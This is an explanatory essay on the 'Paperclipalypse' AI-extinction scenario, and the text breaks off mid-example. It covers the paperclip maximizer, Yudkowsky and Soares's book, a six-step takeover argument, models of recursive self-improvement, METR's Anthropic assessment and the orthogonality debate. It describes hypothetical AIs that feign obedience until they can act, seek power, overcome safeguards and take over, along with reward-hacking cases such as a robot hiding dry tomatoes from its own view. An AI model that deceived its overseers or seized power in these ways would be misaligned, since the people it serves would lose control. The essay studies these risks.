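# The Paperclipalypse Scenario: How a Misaligned Superintelligence Could Cause Human Extinction

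## What the scenario says and where it comes from

Paperclipalypse is a possible future in which superintelligent AIs (AIs that far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) cause the death of every human. Most people who fear this future imagine AIs that are indifferent to humans and, in pursuing some goal of their own, change the planet in ways that humans do not survive. The AIs may also act because they oppose human existence. The theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak named the scenario in April 2023 in a blog essay, *Five Worlds of AI*, about twenty years after people began to worry about it.

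Aaronson and Barak describe five ways AI could turn out, a format they took from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that would follow from different answers to open questions in computational complexity. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints, much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did but remains a tool, and people benefit on the whole. In AI-Dystopia, the same technology leads to surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite. Singularia is a utopia under AIs that act toward humans like benevolent gods. The fifth scenario is Paperclipalypse. Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extremes, expected that reality might mix them, and didn't assign a probability to any of them.

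In the worlds of Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AIs do the science that improves them, no longer rely on humans for hardware and energy, and act in the physical world as agents with goals. Under the methods of 2023, by contrast, a stronger AI required more data, chips and electricity, and humans supplied all three. Aaronson and Barak compare the AIs in these worlds to an alien civilization, or to a new species that has left humans as far behind as humans left *Homo erectus*.

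The utopia and the extinction scenario share their technical assumptions and differ only in how the AIs treat us. Aaronson and Barak say the AIs' kindness in Singularia may come from careful design or may just be a by-product of their human origins. One reader commented under the essay that extinction is far more likely than utopia without a lot of work on getting AI goals right. Aaronson replied that this follows if a superintelligence is a roughly random draw from the space of possible minds. The AIs that humans build may be so far from a random draw that this picture doesn't help, in which case we simply don't know which world to expect. Much of the later argument over AI and extinction expands on this exchange.

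Aaronson and Barak write that the AIs develop nothing like human morality, or even the idea that preserving a variety of species might be useful to them in the long run. The encounter between AI and *Homo sapiens* then ends much as the one between *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals did. Aaronson and Barak add that the usual telling is more abrupt. Some optimization procedure leaves an AI with a strong but oddly specific goal, and within milliseconds the AI works out that killing all humans serves that goal best. If conditions are not yet right, it pretends to be a docile tool and waits. No smaller disaster, such as one that kills a few thousand people, comes first to raise the alarm. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the oddly specific goal is a needless restriction, since the goal need not be simple.

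The scenario doesn't depend on the millisecond timing, which is easy to mock. The lack of warning matters more. If the catastrophe is the first unmistakable evidence of the danger, people can't wait to find out whether the scenario is right, and have to judge it largely by argument and indirect signs.

### The paperclip maximizer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the thought experiment behind the name two decades earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He warned against assuming that an artificial mind would have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no wish to rebel. It could equally have a goal as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. An agent judges its options by its current goals, and changing this one would mean fewer paperclips.

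Bostrom later explains that a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The AI would then turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space "into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

In this scenario, the programmers mean well, the AI bears no grudge, and paperclips are harmless. The LessWrong entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that paperclips make a suitable example because hardly anyone would build such an AI and because the goal carries so little emotional charge. A noble goal would illustrate the point as well, since an AI that cared only about eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporizing every human. In both cases, human life is not among the AI's goals, so it has no reason to leave alone what humans need. Yudkowsky's often-quoted summary, which appears at the top of the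 LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, is that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but their bodies consist of atoms that it "can use for something else".

Bostrom thought humanity should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help prevent other disasters, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. His paperclip image, however, also appears in calls to halt AI development.

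Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), may have used the paperclip example before Bostrom, though it matters little who was first. A contributor to LessWrong had Anthropic's AI model Claude search old mailing lists, and the earliest mention it found was a post by Yudkowsky from 11 March 2003 about a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden more than four months later, but must have written it some time before the conference. Yudkowsky remembers writing an even earlier post and in 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Claude's search found no sign that anyone had.

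In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal and the AI faithfully pursues it. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had a different failure in mind, in which the makers aim at one goal but the AI's internal processes settle on another. This other goal looks random to humans and happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. The editors of the LessWrong entry put "squiggles" in its new title to refer to such structures and get away from the image of an office-supply factory. Researchers call the first case "outer" alignment failure and the second "inner" alignment failure. The 2003 post does not show which failure Yudkowsky was thinking of at the time. It includes a remark, preserved on LessWrong, that such a goal seems stupid to us only because of our "full moral architectures".

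The inner version is more troubling. Programmers who specify the wrong goal can try to specify a better one, but that is not enough if the AI does not reliably end up with the goal they chose.

### The 2025 book

The best-known statement of the case today is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like the present ones, everyone will die. In their view, those methods cannot reliably give an AI goals that include human welfare, and an AI with other goals would take the resources that people need to live.

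MIRI had already written in *The Problem* (2024) that human extinction is the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with today's understanding, but the book gave opponents a definite argument to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument, but concede that this book comes closest to a canonical one. Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, called it by far the clearest presentation of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He recalled that around 2008, like most of his colleagues, he had found such worries comically premature. By 2025 he thought governments had to become more cautious, though he was still much less confident of doom than the book's authors.

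The authors do not expect AIs to be malicious, contrary to the caricature of their account. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates this with orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests to use the land for something else.

### What the terms mean

The thesis depends on how developers currently make AI systems. They train them rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system starts with billions of random numbers, called "weights", which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the system receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly, according to whether it made the right answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the resulting systems as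 "grown, not crafted". Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that engineers can read ordinary software, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. In particular, there is no line of code where developers could look up the AI's goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean something modest when they say such a system has goals. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps, exploits openings and wins, so in their sense it "wants" to win, whether or not it feels anything. Winning is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Protecting its queen is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because doing so helps achieve the final one. For a paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is the final goal, while gaining money, electricity and greater intelligence are instrumental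 goals.

An AI is *misaligned* if it has, or acts on, goals that its developers did not intend and would not want. Misalignment in this sense is common and usually does not threaten human survival. Kraus mentions, for example, chatbots that occasionally encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts, which is a serious failing. The scenario requires a misaligned superintelligence.

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. This excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it could only play chess. It also excludes corporations, because they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter definition. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the book's online supplement, they assume that neither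 individual humans nor groups of humans can compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. A superintelligence in that sense would win a fight with humanity almost by definition, so the dispute becomes whether one can exist and whether the first dangerous AIs would be anywhere near that capable.

People use "doom" even more loosely. In September 2026, after researchers at leading AI companies publicly warned that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. It helps to distinguish three outcomes. In a *takeover*, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world against human wishes. In *disempowerment*, humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive.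 *Extinction* is the death of every human being.

This distinction matters when reading the news. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, warned that same month of an "irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and added that most people could die. Semafor reported his words under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was warning of disempowerment and the possible death of most people, which is grave but weaker than a prediction of Paperclipalypse, in which everyone dies.

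The scenario also leaves out deliberate misuse. Much of the public discussion is about people who might use AI to design a pathogen or start a nuclear war, and ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that many researchers think the danger lies in such misuse. It also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who dismisses the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi". The scenario's proponents don't claim that current AI products are plotting anything. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, an AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

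### The chain of claims

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, outlines their argument chapter by chapter. Superintelligent machines would pursue goals, no human would have intended those goals, taking the resources humans live on would serve them, and the machines would be able to make the world uninhabitable. Aaronson and Barak's version adds two claims: the AI first improves itself very fast, and it gets past human vigilance by pretending to obey. The scenario may not need the fast self-improvement, since LessWrong's contributors observe that an AI of roughly human ability might take over a heavily automated society by some narrow trick. It needs all five of the other claims to end in extinction.

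1. AI takes over the research that produces better AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and superintelligence arrives before humans have learned to understand or control it.
2. The superintelligence has final goals that its developers did not intend, and human survival is not among them.
3. Power and resources would help it to achieve those goals, whatever they are, so it seeks both.
4. The safeguards, technical and legal, fail to prevent this, to detect it or to stop it in time.
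5. The AI, or a group of AIs, prevails over humanity and takes control of the world.
6. It then uses the Earth in ways that people cannot survive, and has no sufficient reason to spare any of them.

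## How AI could improve itself, and how fast

The first claim in the chain goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

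The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that an explosion may not follow even if AI can do all of the research. Each machine may design a better successor but take longer to do it than its predecessor did, because good ideas become harder to find. The work may also depend on something intelligence can't supply, such as computing power.

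Good also set the bar higher than necessary, since an AI can speed up AI research long before it outdoes humans at everything. By 2025 AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, had found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots, then let agents write whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of research, since people write more of anything that becomes easier to write. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

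The loop works through software. Much of AI research consists of finding better training methods, model designs and ways to prepare data. These improvements let a company train a smarter model, or run more copies of its current one, on the chips it already owns. Those AIs then do more research on the same chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm almost immediately, so people who expect a very fast explosion usually expect it to come from software.

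### A simple model of the loop

Economists describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Here, A is the level of the software, and when A doubles, developers need half as much computation to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A doubled about every nine months.

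The speed at which A improves depends on the research effort, R, and on how far the software has already come:

improvement in A per month = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with research effort. If λ were 1, twice the effort would bring twice the progress. It is usually lower, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers can make only once.

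Now suppose that AIs do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, better software makes software grow faster, but if λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AIs are doing all the work and getting better at it.

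Take λ − β = 0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. The times form a shrinking series (1, 0.87, 0.76 and so on), and such a series has a finite sum. All the doublings there could ever be, including the first, fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. With λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before and the total has no limit. If the first doubling takes nine months, the three cases look like this:

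| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8 months | 2.6 months | 4.3 years |
| 0 | 9 months | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| −0.2 | 10.3 months | 31 months | 15 years |

On the accelerating path, A would become infinite in less than six years, which no real quantity does. The exponents can change, and β will rise as researchers use up the available improvements, since any given task must require some minimum amount of computation. Training a large model also takes weeks or months however good the ideas behind it are, and data may run short. Cunningham and colleagues therefore speak of "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth speeds up while all outside inputs stay fixed, and they expect that it could occur for a while and then stop. But the scenario needs only enough doublings to carry AI from roughly human ability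 to far beyond it before growth levels off, and nobody knows how many that is.

The historical record is only a weak guide to the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, so β is clearly positive. That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because better AI software, unlike better seeds, adds to the research effort, and λ could be large enough to make up for β.

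### Would the chips hold the loop back?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the simple model includes only the thinking part of research. A million brilliant AIs sharing one cluster of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Sceptics of a software explosion regard this as the decisive obstacle.

How serious the obstacle is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose a lab in which the two count equally gets a hundred times as much labour but keeps the same chips. If σ is 2, so that labour replaces computing power fairly easily, the effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of extra researchers could make it more than double.

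Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case, assuming that an AI can fully replace a human researcher. When σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and λ must exceed β. When σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight in research. If labour and computing power matter equally, half of λ must exceed β. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

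They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu gathered data on staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computation each company used for training, which gave them 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They took σ to be the percentage by which research computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

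Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily substitute for each other and that an explosion is at least possible. In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Such experiments grow more expensive as the models grow, even while each unit of computation gets cheaper. The estimate then fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

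I wouldn't trust either number very far. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong. The first version has a problem too, because if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should have barely changed the estimate, but the estimate collapsed.

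The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can test an idea on a model a thousandth of the size and reliably predict how it will work at full scale, they can run a thousand tests on the chips needed for one large experiment. A fixed advantage doesn't alter the conditions for an explosion, but one that grew as AIs became better at designing experiments and predicting their results might. Data from before 2025, when humans did nearly all the research, can't show whether the advantage will grow in this way.

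### The conditions in the 2026 papers

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 break the loop into measurable parts. In the September paper, Cunningham and colleagues trace every route by which better software speeds up further improvement in software. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and the strength of a route is the product of its elasticities. In the direct route, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, better software makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the routes add up to more than 1. In the simple model the direct route has strength 1 − β and the core loop has strength λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

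The advantage of this version is that each step can weaken separately. AIs may lack the judgment to pick promising research questions, in which case the supply of human labour would limit progress. There may also be too few chips to run experiments, run AI researchers or train the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated how strong the loop was, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From what companies had reported about their engineers, they put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents came into use. The loop was therefore too weak in September, but it had been getting stronger, and they did not rule out that it would soon pass the threshold.

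In the October paper, Tadepalli objects to the simple model's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can. Software progress then raises both *capability*, the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, the amount of work that AI gets done per chip on those tasks.

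Neither is enough without the other. If only efficiency improves, vast numbers of AI workers end up waiting for the humans who do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips are spread more thinly across them. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion are accordingly a pair:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When A rises by 1%, AI gets η% (eta) more research done per chip, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ% (mu). In this model, σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far one research task can make up for another. The share of human-only tasks only has to shrink fast enough, so AI never has to take over the last of them.

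Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a "return", and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has been doubling every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. If β were 0.5, a return of 1.07 in the simple model would make each doubling take about 98% as long as the one before, which is technically an explosion but not a sudden one. The efficiency estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of them. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

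The 49% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the real chance, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Adding those bottlenecks could only make an explosion harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was at the time, while Tadepalli projected where recent trends would lead if they continued. Their findings are compatible, since the loop could be too weak today and still have an even chance of becoming strong enough.

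### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where a small METR team spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team saw internal data on training, computing power and staff, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for the work free of charge. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

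METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

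The team was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn of 2026, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish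 agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also observes that the case for acceleration rests partly on the unreleased models. Someone who looked only at the public models could still see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace.

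A twofold speed-up on benchmarks may sound modest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Better software is only one source of better AI, and the other is more computing power for training. If software alone accounts for the doubling, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
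2. Labour is only one input into better software, and the other is computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the same pace requires still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as humans alone would supply.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which fits, but I don't think the match adds much. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The second step also assumes a value for σ that, as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates show, nobody has established. With a lower σ, the same doubling would need much more labour, or no amount of labour would be enough.

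If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra continues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR's finding doesn't establish that the loop can sustain itself, because the economists' condition holds computing power fixed and Anthropic's was growing throughout. When the stock of chips is growing, even a weak loop speeds up progress substantially. In the simple model, if the stock grows at a steady rate n, software eventually grows at the rate λn/(β − λ), as long as λ is smaller than β. With a human workforce growing at the same rate n, software would grow at only λn/β. AI researchers therefore double the growth rate of software when λ is half of β, which is far too low for an explosion, and triple it when λ is two thirds of β. So a doubling is consistent with both the early stage of an explosion and a loop that will settle at a faster, steady pace.

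On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. The policy requires that the company observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the difference. Zinner (2026) stresses in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and that the public has not seen the forecasts. A day before the filing, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

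Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months earlier without noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. Figures in the unredacted report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. The crossing is hard to detect partly because benchmarks measure finished models, so a faster trend shows up only after the research that caused it. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

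### How much the scenario needs speed

In the Paperclipalypse scenario, one AI improves itself so fast that people get no warning and it pulls far ahead of everything that might oppose it.

If AI goes from useful assistant to superintelligence within months, people will have little time to notice that its goals are wrong, let alone agree on a response. Anthropic's experience suggests that even the company doing the research could be slow to notice. AIs that cause small, visible accidents would come only a few months before AIs that could cause human extinction. Christiano's November 2026 forecast is similar. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until safety catches up.

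In the growth model, an explosion could turn a company's short lead into dominance, but only if growth accelerates. Suppose a second company follows the same path as the first, nine months behind, and the leader's software is twice as good when the second company starts. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is eight times as good as the second company's on the accelerating path in the table, still twice as good with steady growth, and only 1.2 times as good on the slowing path. Theft of software or publication of the key ideas would narrow the gap in all three cases.

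Even then, the leader would be ahead in software but not necessarily in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimising AI training, from "broad" ones that affect the wider economy, and point out that the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. An AI could be superb at making language models cheaper to train without knowing how to run a factory or mislead a government.

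If progress takes ten or fifteen years instead, two later claims in the chain become weaker. The first is that every safeguard fails. Misaligned AIs of moderate ability would probably misbehave in ways that people could see, study and learn to prevent, and governments would have time to pass laws. The second is that one AI prevails over everyone else. That AI would face rivals nearly as capable as itself, some of which might be working for humans.

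The scenario's other claims don't depend on how fast AI improves. If training gives AIs goals that nobody intended, it can do so whether progress is slow or fast, though slower progress would give researchers more chances to find a better method. Power and resources are useful to an AI with such goals whether it became intelligent in a month or over a decade, and humans need breathable air and farmland in either case.

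Slow progress has dangers too. Over ten years, companies and armies would probably hand much of their work to AIs, including running factories, power grids and weapons. People might already have given control of most of these to a superintelligence that emerged gradually, whereas one that appeared suddenly in 2027 would have to take it against resistance. Visible warnings help only if people act on them, which is less likely when each new generation of AI is profitable and only slightly more dangerous than the last.

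## How training could give an AI the wrong goals

However fast AI improves, the scenario requires it to have final goals that give no weight to humans. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a superintelligence could have such goals. A more practical question is how likely training is to produce them, and since 2025 experiments on language models have begun to provide evidence.

### Could a superintelligence want paperclips?

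In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. This was a response to many people's first reaction to the paperclip maximizer, which is that a highly intelligent system wouldn't want something so stupid. The name refers to axes at right angles on a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

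The argument starts from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. These skills work the same way for any end. An AI that understands factories, markets and human psychology can use that knowledge to plan how to make the most vaccine or the most paperclips. Bostrom thinks we find this hard to believe because we have met so few kinds of mind. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds.

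Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, not about which goals an AI will probably have or how hard it is to give it good ones.

One serious objection is that a superintelligence would also be better than us at moral reasoning. If humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, a superintelligence can too, and it should notice that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that Bostrom's side switches between two meanings of "intelligence". They say the AI would need general intelligence to outgrow human control, but the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrower, instrumental kind. There is some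 evidence that intelligence and moral judgment go together in people. In a summary of his work on the question, Dung cites Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the most striking exception.

Dung (2024) grants in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. It would still need a reason to act on their conclusions, and a paperclip maximizer has none, because becoming moral would mean fewer paperclips. Humans revise their goals after reflection, but Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. This suggestion is shaky, since hunger strikers put a cause ahead of eating. Dung also suggests that humans and AIs may differ in this respect, which is easier to defend.

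A more ambitious version of the objection holds that moral knowledge moves whoever has it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this would protect us only if three disputed views were all true:

- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense Häggström needs: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
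- Moral internalism: an agent that knows them must act on them.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to reject internalism more often than others do, which would make the true share smaller.

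Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists accept that a person could lecture brilliantly on ethics without caring about it, and deny only that such a person is making sincere moral judgments. So if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

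These replies show that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, but the scenario requires more than that. The philosopher Peter Railton has argued that learning what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other, so very intelligent systems would normally develop moral abilities too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. In living things, intelligence evolved to serve survival and flourishing, so what an organism learns depends on what it values.

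But AIs did not evolve, and developers train many of them by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Dung observes that a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward, however pointless the result. Some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the full range of real-world abilities in this way. Language models get much of their ability from human writing, which is full of human values, and nobody can determine by reasoning alone how much of those values they take on.

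### When the reward is wrong

Suppose developers want a simulated robot to keep tomatoes watered. They need a reward that a computer can calculate, so they reward the robot for having as few dry tomatoes in view as possible. At first this works. The robot stumbles around and sometimes waters a plant. It then sees one fewer dry tomato and gets a slightly higher reward, so it learns to water more often. But watering is slow, and the plants dry out again. At some point the robot happens to put a bucket over its head. It now sees no dry tomatoes and gets the highest possible reward, so training makes it more and more likely to do this again. It ends up wearing the bucket while the plants wither.

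*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions this case, from a 2017 experiment, as an example of *reward misspecification*, in which developers reward something other than what they want. The training procedure worked correctly, but the reward was wrong, so a cleverer robot would only have found the bucket sooner.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same mistake on a larger scale. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026) names the difficulty after the king who got exactly what he asked for.

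### When the reward is right and the goal is still wrong

Better rewards would not solve everything. In another experiment that Thorstad describes, an agent in a simple video game learned to open chests with keys. The designers rewarded it for opening chests, which is what they wanted it to do, but keys were scarce and chests were plentiful during training.

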